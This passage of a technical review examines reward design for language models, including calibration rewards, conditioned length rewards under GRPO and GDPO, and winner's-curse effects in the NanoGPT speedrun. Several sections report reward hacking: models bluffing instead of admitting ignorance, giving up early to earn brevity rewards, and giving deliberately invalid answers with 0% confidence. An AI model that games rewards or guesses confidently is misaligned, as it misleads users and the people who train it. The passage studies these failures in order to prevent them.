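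The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that admits ignorance might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user. But the grading instructions give a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations a 5 or 6, so bluffing could still earn a higher score. Using language models as graders also encourages guessing, because they sometimes accept wrong answers.

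Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but this does not measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would get a perfect score on this measure.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a better grading rule affects training directly only when the benchmark also supplies training data, as the school mathematics set GSM8K sometimes does. The rule's indirect effect, through developers who choose training methods by their benchmark scores, may matter more.

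### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of setting a threshold, engineers can train a model to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

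where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is the Brier score.

This might seem to reward deliberate errors, because a model that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. But if an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

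The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which is larger for answers more likely to be correct. A deliberate error earns 0, while an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 if the model reports that chance truthfully.

That margin is narrow, and it depends on giving correctness enough weight. If a correct answer earned only half a point before the Brier score was subtracted, an honest answer would earn $p^2 - p/2$ on average. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so a deliberate error would score better on hard questions.

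Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a different error term, the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With that term, an honest answer scores lower than a deliberate error unless it is at least about 65% likely to be correct. The researchers showed models up to five random draws from five options and asked them to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% for the model trained with the Brier score. The logarithmic score did not cause this collapse on ordinary questions, although accuracy was somewhat lower.

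The main experiments trained one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the new reward with a binary one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated within ten bands of confidence.

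| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.40 |
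| | Binary | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. After training with the binary reward, the model gave nearly every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 90% to 100%. A model that gave 100% confidence every time and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37.

The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the binary-trained model never practiced stating its confidence. When the researchers trained a second model to judge the binary-trained model's answers, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.07. This means the answers and reasoning contained much of the information needed to judge them. But the second model's judgments were less reliable on the other tests, where the error was 0.24. Prompting the binary-trained model to analyze its own uncertainty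 hardly helped, leaving the error at 0.34.

Calibration also does not stop a model from guessing. The trained model still answers every question, and the user has to decide how much confidence is enough. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward but also draws on the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

### Why the error term must apply to wrong answers too

An engineer who thinks in terms of pass-then-rank might use the Brier score as a tiebreak among correct answers only. Under this conditioned reward, a correct answer with stated confidence $q$ would earn $1 - (1-q)^2$, and a wrong answer would earn 0 whatever its stated confidence.

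| Answer | Binary | Brier score on every answer | Brier score on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100% sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 60% sure | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, 60% sure | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Wrong, 100% sure | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under the conditioned reward, the average reward is $p\,(1-(1-q)^2)$, which is highest at $q = 1$ for every value of $p$ above 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.50 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.60 if it claims to be certain. The tiebreak would therefore teach the model to claim certainty about everything, because stating any doubt lowers its reward when it is right and has no effect when it is wrong. This is worse than a plain binary reward, which gives a model no reason to prefer one stated confidence over another.

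Applying the Brier score to every answer still puts correctness first. Correct answers earn between 0 and 1, and wrong answers earn between −1 and 0, so no wrong answer outranks a correct one. Unlike pass-then-rank, this reward also ranks failures instead of tying them. That ranking is necessary because a model's confidence in its mistakes shows whether its confidence drops on questions beyond its knowledge.

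### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, does penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, cites Kalai and colleagues' argument. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer from memory. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt tells a model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The quoted prompt does not include the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

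The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By late 2026, the top score was 54, although the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

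The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's misses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or admissions of ignorance. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from its published accuracy and net score.

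| Model | Wrong answers as a share of misses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% |

A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model in that comparison, and 22% wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 is more accurate, but Carbon has the higher net score, 54 to 46. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 only 2. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon with any penalty below about 0.54 points. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and either might answer differently if told the penalty.

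For the company's overall ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the total weight and the avoidance of hallucinations 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of misses that are wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance, so it can rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 replaced a few admissions of ignorance with correct answers, its wrong answers would make up more of its remaining misses. On the rounded figures, the higher accuracy and the higher hallucination rate would almost exactly cancel out in its overall score.

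Other tests give very different rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. These rates are comparable only when they come from the same questions and use the same definition of hallucination.

### Whether grading causes the differences

The AA-Omniscience results show that leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, but not why. Each model's rate covers a different set of questions, because it counts only the questions that model did not answer correctly. A model that knows more is left with more obscure questions, which may be easier or harder for it to recognize as beyond its knowledge.

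The developers also train their models on different data and with different methods, and they do not publish all their rewards. Companies that compete on the same right-or-wrong benchmarks produce models with guessing rates as far apart as 4% and 59%. This suggests that the benchmarks alone do not determine how much models guess, and that a developer can reduce guessing a great deal without any change to them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's rise in the overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, so reducing guessing can also benefit a developer commercially.

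Smaller models vary in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, mainly because Llama declined to answer more often. A model can also decline too often. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. A penalty for wrong answers that is too high for the intended use would encourage this.

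Guessing has other possible causes. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise before any right-or-wrong grading, when a model first learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during later training tend to reward confident answers, correct or not. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause in the mechanism inside the model that determines whether it answers or abstains.

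Comparing the same model before and after training comes closer to isolating a cause. GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterward. But that stage of training changed many things at once, and its rewards were not simply right-or-wrong grades.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of one model under different grading rules. One copy earned half a point for abstaining. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% of the copy graded only right or wrong, and its calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.37. For these measurements, the researchers told the model never to abstain because they needed an answer and a confidence level for every question. The published comparison therefore shows that credit for abstaining made the model slightly less overconfident, but not how much less it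 would have guessed if allowed to abstain.

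## What the tiebreak teaches once answers pass

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and every token adds time and expense. A natural pass-then-rank criterion for these models puts correct answers ahead of wrong ones, then ranks the correct answers from shortest to longest. The secondary reward for stated confidence had to cover wrong answers too, because a model should learn to state low confidence in them. But a reward for brevity should cover only correct answers, because a short wrong answer is hardly more useful than a long one, and a model rewarded for any short answer can earn the reward by giving up early.

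### The easier reward comes first

The simplest design adds the two rewards. *GDPO*, an NVIDIA study by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), trained open reasoning models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each attempt earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. After about 100 of the 500 training steps, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was earning nearly the full length reward, but its correctness had dipped.

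A model can learn to stop sooner on any problem, but learning to answer correctly is harder. The training updates toward short answers are also larger at first. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and, independently, stays within the length limit half the time. The variance $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so training initially pushes about five times as hard toward short answers as toward correct ones.

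Liu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, giving length a smaller weight, on a model with 7 billion parameters. With ordinary GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on the AIME mathematics contest by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share.

With a weight of 1 on the length reward, the share of AIME answers within the length limit rose from 14.4% to 97.9%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. If results on the training problems were similar, the model gained 83.5 points of length reward and lost 5.2 points of correctness, which would raise the total reward at any weight above about 0.06.

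Rewards for good working habits can crowd out correctness in the same way. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a score for word overlap with the correct answer plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed as the outputs grew too long, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the length limit.

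### Paying only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues then made length a conditioned reward, earned only if the answer was also correct. A short correct answer earned 2, a long correct answer 1, and any wrong answer 0. For single attempts, this scoring is exactly a pass-then-rank criterion.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-7B with each reward and with two algorithms, GRPO and their own variant, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

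| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| On every answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| On every answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| On correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| On correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditioned reward improved accuracy with both algorithms and let the model write long answers more often. Early in training, correctness dipped only slightly. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily raised the share of long answers, as intended.

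AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain with GDPO is between one and two problems. Across all five mathematics tests, conditioning raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% but left GRPO's at 68.3%. The comparison has no model trained on correctness alone, which would show how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

Rewarding brevity only in answers that pass removes the reward for short, wrong answers. But training raises the average score over attempts, so a model can still learn to write shorter answers even if fewer of them are correct.

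### What separate normalization changes

GRPO adds an attempt's rewards together before comparing the total with the rest of the group. Suppose a group has two attempts, and the worse one earns neither reward. If the better attempt earns both rewards instead of one, the gap in total reward doubles, but so does the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the better attempt the same advantage in both cases.

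GDPO normalizes each reward first and then adds the results. If $c_i$ is attempt $i$'s correctness reward and $s_i$ its length reward, then

$$A_i = \frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \frac{s_i-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The attempt that earns both rewards now gets twice the advantage of the one that earns a single reward. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. (Liu and colleagues also give an example in which three attempts earn equal totals from different rewards. They expect GDPO to tell these attempts apart, but with equal weights the two terms cancel exactly.)

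Separate normalization also changes how much each reward counts. Suppose one of 16 attempts is correct and half are short. Being correct then raises an attempt's advantage by 4.1 and being short raises it by 2.0, whereas the summed version weights them equally. That helps correctness on hard problems. But if half the attempts are correct and only one is long, being short raises the advantage by 4.1 and being correct raises it by 2.0. GDPO gives more weight to whichever reward splits the attempts less evenly, so it doesn't by itself put correctness first. This weighting may be why it left so few long answers.

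Dropping the division also keeps large gaps larger than small ones, but it worked badly in another of the study's experiments, in which Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools in a required format. Averaged over five runs, the model got the format right 76.3% of the time with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without the division. But GDPO has not helped everyone, as Verma reports in the chapter "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

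### Length rewards on wrong answers

Two other studies compared applying length rewards to all answers with applying them only to correct ones. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged its results over five mathematics tests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

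| Study | Length reward or penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Before this training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| | None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| | On every answer | 60.2% | 4,658 |
| | On correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Lee and colleagues | Before this training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| | None | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| | On every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| | On correct answers only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
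| | On correct answers only, second run | 59.6% | 591 |

Applying the length reward to every answer, correct or not, failed in both studies, but in opposite ways. Han and colleagues' model wrote more than it did with no length reward. Han and colleagues suggest that a short wrong answer and a long correct one earned similar totals, which made the incentive to shorten correct answers less clear. Lee and colleagues' model became too brief to reason properly and solved none of the 30 problems on AIME 2025.

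Han and colleagues' results are somewhat erratic. When only correct answers earned the length reward and the weight on correctness was fixed at 1.0, answers grew from 3,243 to 4,482 tokens as the weight on length rose from 0.9 to 1.5. They attribute this to the model exploiting the correctness reward, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

Lee and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the collapse. When every attempt in a group is wrong, only the length penalty separates them. Suppose two wrong attempts use 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, whether the penalty's weight is 0.3 or 0.01. Even a small weight therefore has its full effect whenever all attempts fail, and it trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

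Lee and colleagues overstate this effect when they describe it as an advantage that can grow without limit, because no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. They also report collapses with very small penalties on wrong answers, but those runs are hard to interpret because the printed formula penalizes *short* wrong answers, while the text describes a penalty on long ones.

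The failure of the second correct-only run is the more important result. Limiting the length reward to correct answers means that a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. But when every attempt in a group passes, differences in reward again depend only on length, and the weight on the length reward again cancels out.

### When long correct answers fall below average

Problems can begin well before every attempt passes. In *Think Twice*, a technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, Vollmer (2026) derives the point at which a conditioned length reward starts to discourage correct answers.

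Suppose a fraction $p$ of the attempts at a problem is correct, and a fraction $q$ of the correct ones is short. Short correct answers earn 1, long correct answers earn $1-k$ and wrong answers earn 0. The group's average reward is

$$\mu = p\,\bigl(q + (1-q)(1-k)\bigr) = p\,\bigl(1-k(1-q)\bigr).$$

Training discourages any attempt whose reward is below the average, so it discourages long correct answers whenever

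$$1-k < p\,\bigl(1-k(1-q)\bigr).$$

Vollmer set $k$ to 0.5 and counted an answer as short if it was no longer than the median correct answer, which makes $q$ about 0.5. The condition then becomes $0.5 < 0.75p$, or $p > 2/3$.

For example, if 12 of 16 attempts are correct and six of those are short, the average reward is 9/16, or 0.5625. Before any division, the advantages are +0.44 for a short correct answer, −0.06 for a long correct answer and −0.56 for a wrong one. The answers are ranked as the designer intended, but training makes the long correct ones less likely, even when their reasoning is valid.

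A smaller deduction raises the threshold but never removes it. The table assumes that half the correct answers are short.

| Deduction for a long answer | Share of correct attempts above which training discourages long correct ones |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 40% |

The same arithmetic applies to Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward, because 2, 1 and 0 are in the same proportions as 1, 0.5 and 0. The threshold is $1/(1+q)$ with or without separate normalization, so GDPO changes how strongly training discourages a long correct answer, but not the threshold at which it starts to.

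The fixed 4,000-token limit in their reward is an important safeguard, however, because the pressure to shorten answers disappears once every correct answer fits. With a median as the limit, about half the correct answers are still too long however brief the model becomes, so training keeps pushing for shorter ones.

### The damage in Metis-1.6

Vollmer, who built the Metis models alone, used this reward to train a reasoning specialist from a version of the larger model. The table shows its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a 2026 contest of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

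| Training step | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9% | 978 | 12.1% |
| 40 | 43.9% | 1,122 | 36.4% |
| 50 | 41.4% | 1,002 | 42.4% |
| 78 | 34.3% | 676 | 24.2% |

By step 78, more than 56.7% of the attempts in a group passed on average, and the easier groups had crossed the two-thirds threshold. Vollmer attributes the decline to the negative advantages given to correct answers that were roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens long. The good scores at step 40 show that fairly short reasoning was not harmful in itself. But answers at step 78 were even shorter, and no parallel run used a different reward, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

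An earlier stage of the same project shows how a preference for brevity can spread from one task to another. About three-quarters of the training prompts asked for tool calls or particular formats, which a model can handle in a few hundred tokens, and none of the prompts were science questions. By step 198, the score on an instruction-following test had risen from 71.1% to 84.5%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, had fallen from 52.0% to 43.4%. The median GPQA answer was about a fifth of its former length. Vollmer concludes that the model had learned to treat difficult science questions like checklists.

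The proposed repair for the length reward is to clamp the advantage of every correct answer at zero:

$$A_i \leftarrow \max(0, A_i).$$

In the 12-of-16 example, the long correct answers would get 0 instead of −0.06. Training would still encourage the short correct answers and discourage the wrong ones. Long answers could still become rarer, because making short ones more likely leaves less probability for everything else. But training would no longer directly lower the probability of each token in a valid solution.

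Vollmer used the clamp on three other specialists but never reran the reasoning specialist with it. The knowledge specialist improved from 12.1% to 33.3% on the HMMT problems, which is encouraging, but it trained for only 18 steps. The other two trained for 20 and 2 steps. The reasoning specialist was still doing well at step 50, so these runs were too short to show whether the clamp prevents the later decline.

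### Comparing correct answers with one another

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix in *Think Dense, Not Long*. They compare an answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers, then multiply the length term by the group's pass rate, so length has little effect on problems the model rarely solves.

Their diagnosis differs from Vollmer's. They argue that wrong answers, which earn 0, drag down the group's average and cause excessive penalties for correct answers, especially on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer with $\ell_i$ tokens earns $1-\gamma\ell_i$, and the average correct answer has $\bar\ell$ tokens. Rearranging their formula for its advantage, before any division, gives

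$$A_i = (1-p)(1-\gamma\bar\ell) - \gamma(\ell_i - \bar\ell).$$

The second term already compares the answer with other correct answers. The first term is a bonus for being correct, and it is largest when few attempts pass. When the group contains wrong answers, this bonus helps offset the penalty on long correct ones, but it vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. The algebra therefore supports Vollmer's claim that the danger is with easy problems.

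Peng and colleagues' experiments point to the same conclusion. An ordinary length penalty lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 85.1% without the penalty to 76.1% with it. On the much harder AIME 2025, accuracy fell only from 25.0% to 23.3%. In another test, they kept the pass-rate scaling but went back to comparing correct answers with the whole group. Answers on MATH-500 grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973, though they should have become shorter if that comparison penalized length too heavily.

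Their method still works well, whatever the explanation. The model trained with it scored 85.0% on GSM8K with 37% fewer tokens than the model trained without a length penalty. On AIME 2025 it scored 26.5%, compared with 21.9% without the pass-rate scaling, but the test has only 30 problems, so this gap is also less than two problems.

When every attempt passes, the method discourages correct answers that are longer than average, which Vollmer's clamp prevents. The GSM8K result suggests that this is not always harmful. A weak enough length term may remove mostly repetition.

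### Making length depend on difficulty

*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reverses the preference for shorter answers on hard problems. Longer correct answers earn less when more than 75% of the attempts at a problem pass and more when fewer than 25% pass, while length has no effect in between. Wrong answers always earn 0.

The largest possible adjustment is 0.2. It stays small even when every attempt passes, because Wu and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If they also divided by it, as GRPO does, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equal halves of an all-correct group would become a difference of 2, as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group where half the attempts pass.

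On the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the method averaged 65.6% across eight tests, compared with 65.5% for GRPO without a length reward, and used 16% fewer tokens. Most of the reduction came from easy problems. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average answer shrank from 812 tokens to 203 with no change in accuracy, while answers on AIME 2025 hardly shrank.

Doubling the largest penalty to 0.4 lowered correctness during training. Extending the hard-problem bonus to wrong answers made the model write much longer answers on AIME 2025 without solving more problems. Making the second reward conditional on correctness is therefore just as necessary when it favors long answers as when it favors short ones.

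Lee and colleagues' fix adjusts the weight on length during training. The weight rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5% if accuracy drops by more than two percentage points over 100 steps. This resembles the changing weight in constrained optimization, except that the constraint is on recent losses of accuracy. The method also measures length against a budget that follows the average length of correct answers. It cut the average MATH-500 answer by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.4%.

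### Smooth gates

All these methods use a gate that is either open or closed. Verma's repair for the search model is a gate that opens gradually. If $f$ is the word-overlap score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the combined score for good working habits, the reward is

$$r = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,b,$$

where $\sigma$ here is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The multiplier on $b$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the model then stopped raising its reward at the expense of correct answers.

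Verma gives two reasons for preferring a smooth gate to a hard one. The first is that a sudden switch makes the reward jagged and the updates unstable, though this matters less in reinforcement learning, which does not need a smooth reward. The second, stronger reason is that a nearly correct answer that draws on the retrieved text gets a higher reward than a nearly correct guess, so the model can learn to use the text before it gets many answers fully right.

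The drawback is that correctness no longer has strict priority. An answer with an overlap of 0.5 and a habits score of 1 gets 0.81, while an answer with an overlap of 0.7 and a habits score of 0 gets 0.70. The gate also cancels the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so a model that fails after twelve repeated searches gets the same 0 as one that fails after a single good search. If wasteful failures are a problem, the penalty for them has to be applied outside the gate.

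### When the second criterion stays second

A tiebreak such as brevity needs to apply only to correct answers, because brevity has little value in a wrong one. This condition is not sufficient, because it determines only how attempts are ranked, while training also depends on the gaps between their scores and on the average score. Correctness takes priority most reliably when the length term is weak or absent on problems the model often fails, and when normalization cannot magnify that term on problems the model always solves. A fixed length limit is also safer than a target that tightens as the model improves.

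No study has compared all these repairs on the same model. The methods of Peng et al. and Wu et al. have the best support so far, since both saved many tokens on easy problems and kept accuracy on hard ones close to what training without a length reward achieves. Vollmer's clamp is simpler but still needs a proper test.

Overall accuracy is a poor check on whether a tiebreak has begun to outweigh correctness, because results on easy problems can obscure losses on hard ones. With Lee and colleagues' method, accuracy fell only 0.4 points across MATH-500, but it fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

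## Why winning candidates sit just inside the pass mark

When somebody compares many finished candidates under a pass-then-rank criterion and keeps only the winner, that winner has often barely passed. Suppose several engineers write programs that simulate a satellite's orbit in small time steps. To pass, a program's error must be no more than 1%, and the fastest passing program wins. Doubling the length of the steps halves the running time but quadruples the error. If a program takes 40 seconds with an error of 0.25%, doubling its steps cuts the time to 20 seconds and raises the error to 1%, which still passes. Any program with an error below 1% is slower than it needs to be, and loses to one with an error of exactly 1%.

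More generally, let $T(e)$ be the shortest running time possible with error $e$, and let $\tau$ be the largest error the gate accepts. If allowing more error always saves time, then

$$T(e) > T(\tau) \quad \text{for every } e < \tau,$$

so the fastest passing candidate has an error of exactly $\tau$. An organizer who chose 1% as the worst tolerable error, and hoped for better, gets 1%. With a pass mark of 4%, the winner would take 10 seconds and have four times the error.

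Real candidates rarely land exactly on the pass mark, but the closest passing one tends to get nearer to it as the number of candidates grows. If their errors are spread evenly from 0% to 2%, the largest passing error is on average about 0.2 percentage points below the mark with ten candidates, and about 0.002 points below it with a thousand.

The argument fails when speed and accuracy don't conflict. An unnecessary calculation can waste time and add rounding error, so removing it improves both. Longer steps might also stop saving time at some point, for instance because each one needs more internal corrections. If the fastest possible program has an error of 0.6%, it wins whether the pass mark is 1% or 4%. An organizer can check for this by loosening the pass mark slightly. If the winner stays the same, the mark did not determine its error.

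A winner at the boundary isn't necessarily a bad result. If the 1% pass mark already includes a safety margin, extra accuracy would have been wasted. A winner at the boundary is a problem when the pass mark is a rough proxy for something else, or when the measurement is noisy.

### Lucky passes

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 candidates. Ten are good and always pass, while the other 990 are bad but each have a 2% chance of passing by luck. On average, about 20 bad candidates pass, so about two-thirds of the candidates that pass are bad. This happens even though the test rejects 98% of bad candidates, because there are 99 times as many bad candidates as good ones.

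Ranking by speed can make this worse. If the bad candidates are faster, perhaps because they skip part of the work, any that pass will beat all ten good ones. The chance that none of the 990 bad candidates passes is about two in a billion, so the winner is almost certainly bad. Even if bad candidates passed only once in 1,000 tries, at least one would pass 63% of the time.

This is a form of the winner's curse, which the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in 1971 for auctions of drilling rights, where the company that most overestimates a field's oil tends to make the highest bid. The same effect occurs in the tiebreak. If an engineer times 1,000 equally fast programs once each, and random delays make the times vary with a standard deviation of 1 second, the best recorded time will be about 3.2 seconds too low.

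Repeating the test helps a lot. If the engineer retests all 30 passing candidates, an average of only 0.4 bad ones pass again, but there is still a 33% chance that at least one does. A third test cuts that chance to 0.8%. Retesting works only if luck is independent from one test to the next. A candidate that passes because of a permanent gap in the test will pass every time.

Noise is most likely to change a result near the pass mark, and the conflict between speed and accuracy draws candidates there. If the orbit programs' measured errors typically vary by 0.05 percentage points, a program with a true error of 1.05% passes 16% of the time, while one with a true error of 1.5% almost never passes.

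### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good place to look for these effects because its entrants publish their code and results. They train a 124-million-parameter language model on a fixed collection of web text. The target loss of 3.28 comes from a replication of GPT-2 by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. According to METR, an organization that measures AI systems' abilities, 77 records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March 2026.

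Training the same recipe with a different random seed gives a slightly different loss, so an entrant could rerun an inadequate recipe until one run met the target by luck. To prevent this, the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, apply the target to the average loss over several runs. An entrant must provide enough runs to show, with p < 0.01, that the average meets the target, which means that a recipe whose true average just missed the target would have less than a 1% chance of producing results this good.

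*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect's August 2026 study of AI agents in the speedrun, uses a stricter version. A recipe had to average below 3.27859 over eight runs, and one with a true average of 3.28 would do so about once in a thousand tries. This implies that single runs typically vary by 0.0013. With that much noise, a recipe with a true average of 3.281 has a 22% chance of getting below 3.28 in one run and a 92% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Its chance of passing the eight-run test is less than one in a million.

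Some winning entries in the contest had so little margin that they later turned out to miss the pass mark. The organizers had waived the statistical test for entries that changed only how efficiently the code used the hardware, since such changes should not affect the loss. Later testing showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged a loss of 3.281. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, had made a small change to the number format while re-timing an earlier record, and thought this was the likely cause. A recipe with a larger margin would still have passed after the same change. The organizers kept the four records as valid.

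### What the agents' margins measured

Prime Intellect's agents set their 2,930-step record in May 2026, in the step-counting version of the speedrun. They could change only the training algorithm, its schedule, the model's starting weights and a few other settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's archive, Anthropic's Claude Code set the record with about 2,200 training runs, while OpenAI's Codex made about 8,200 and got no lower than 2,950 steps.

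During the experiment, another agent monitored progress for Prime Intellect. The agent listed a "margin" of +0.00439 for a 2,950-step recipe tested 31 times, and +0.00446 for a 2,949-step recipe tested eight times. Prime Intellect does not define "margin". If it meant the gap between the average loss and the 3.28 pass mark, both recipes would have passed comfortably, and the agents could have cut many more steps, since the average over 31 runs is uncertain by only about 0.0002.

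The numbers make better sense if the margin is the gap multiplied by the square root of the number of runs:

$$m = (3.28 - \bar{L})\sqrt{n},$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss and $n$ the number of runs. This is a natural measure because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of $n$. The August threshold fits it too, since 0.00141 × √8 is almost exactly 0.004. If the limit in May was also 0.004, these recipes exceeded it by only 10% and 12%. Their average losses would have been about 3.2792 and 3.2784. This reading is an inference, and the margins belong to interim recipes rather than to the 2,930-step record.

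On this reading, the number of test runs also affects how far below the target the winner lands. With eight runs, a recipe must average 0.0014 below the target of 3.28 to pass, but with 31 runs, 0.0007 is enough. An agent can therefore use more computing power on testing so that its recipe can pass closer to the target, which saves training steps.

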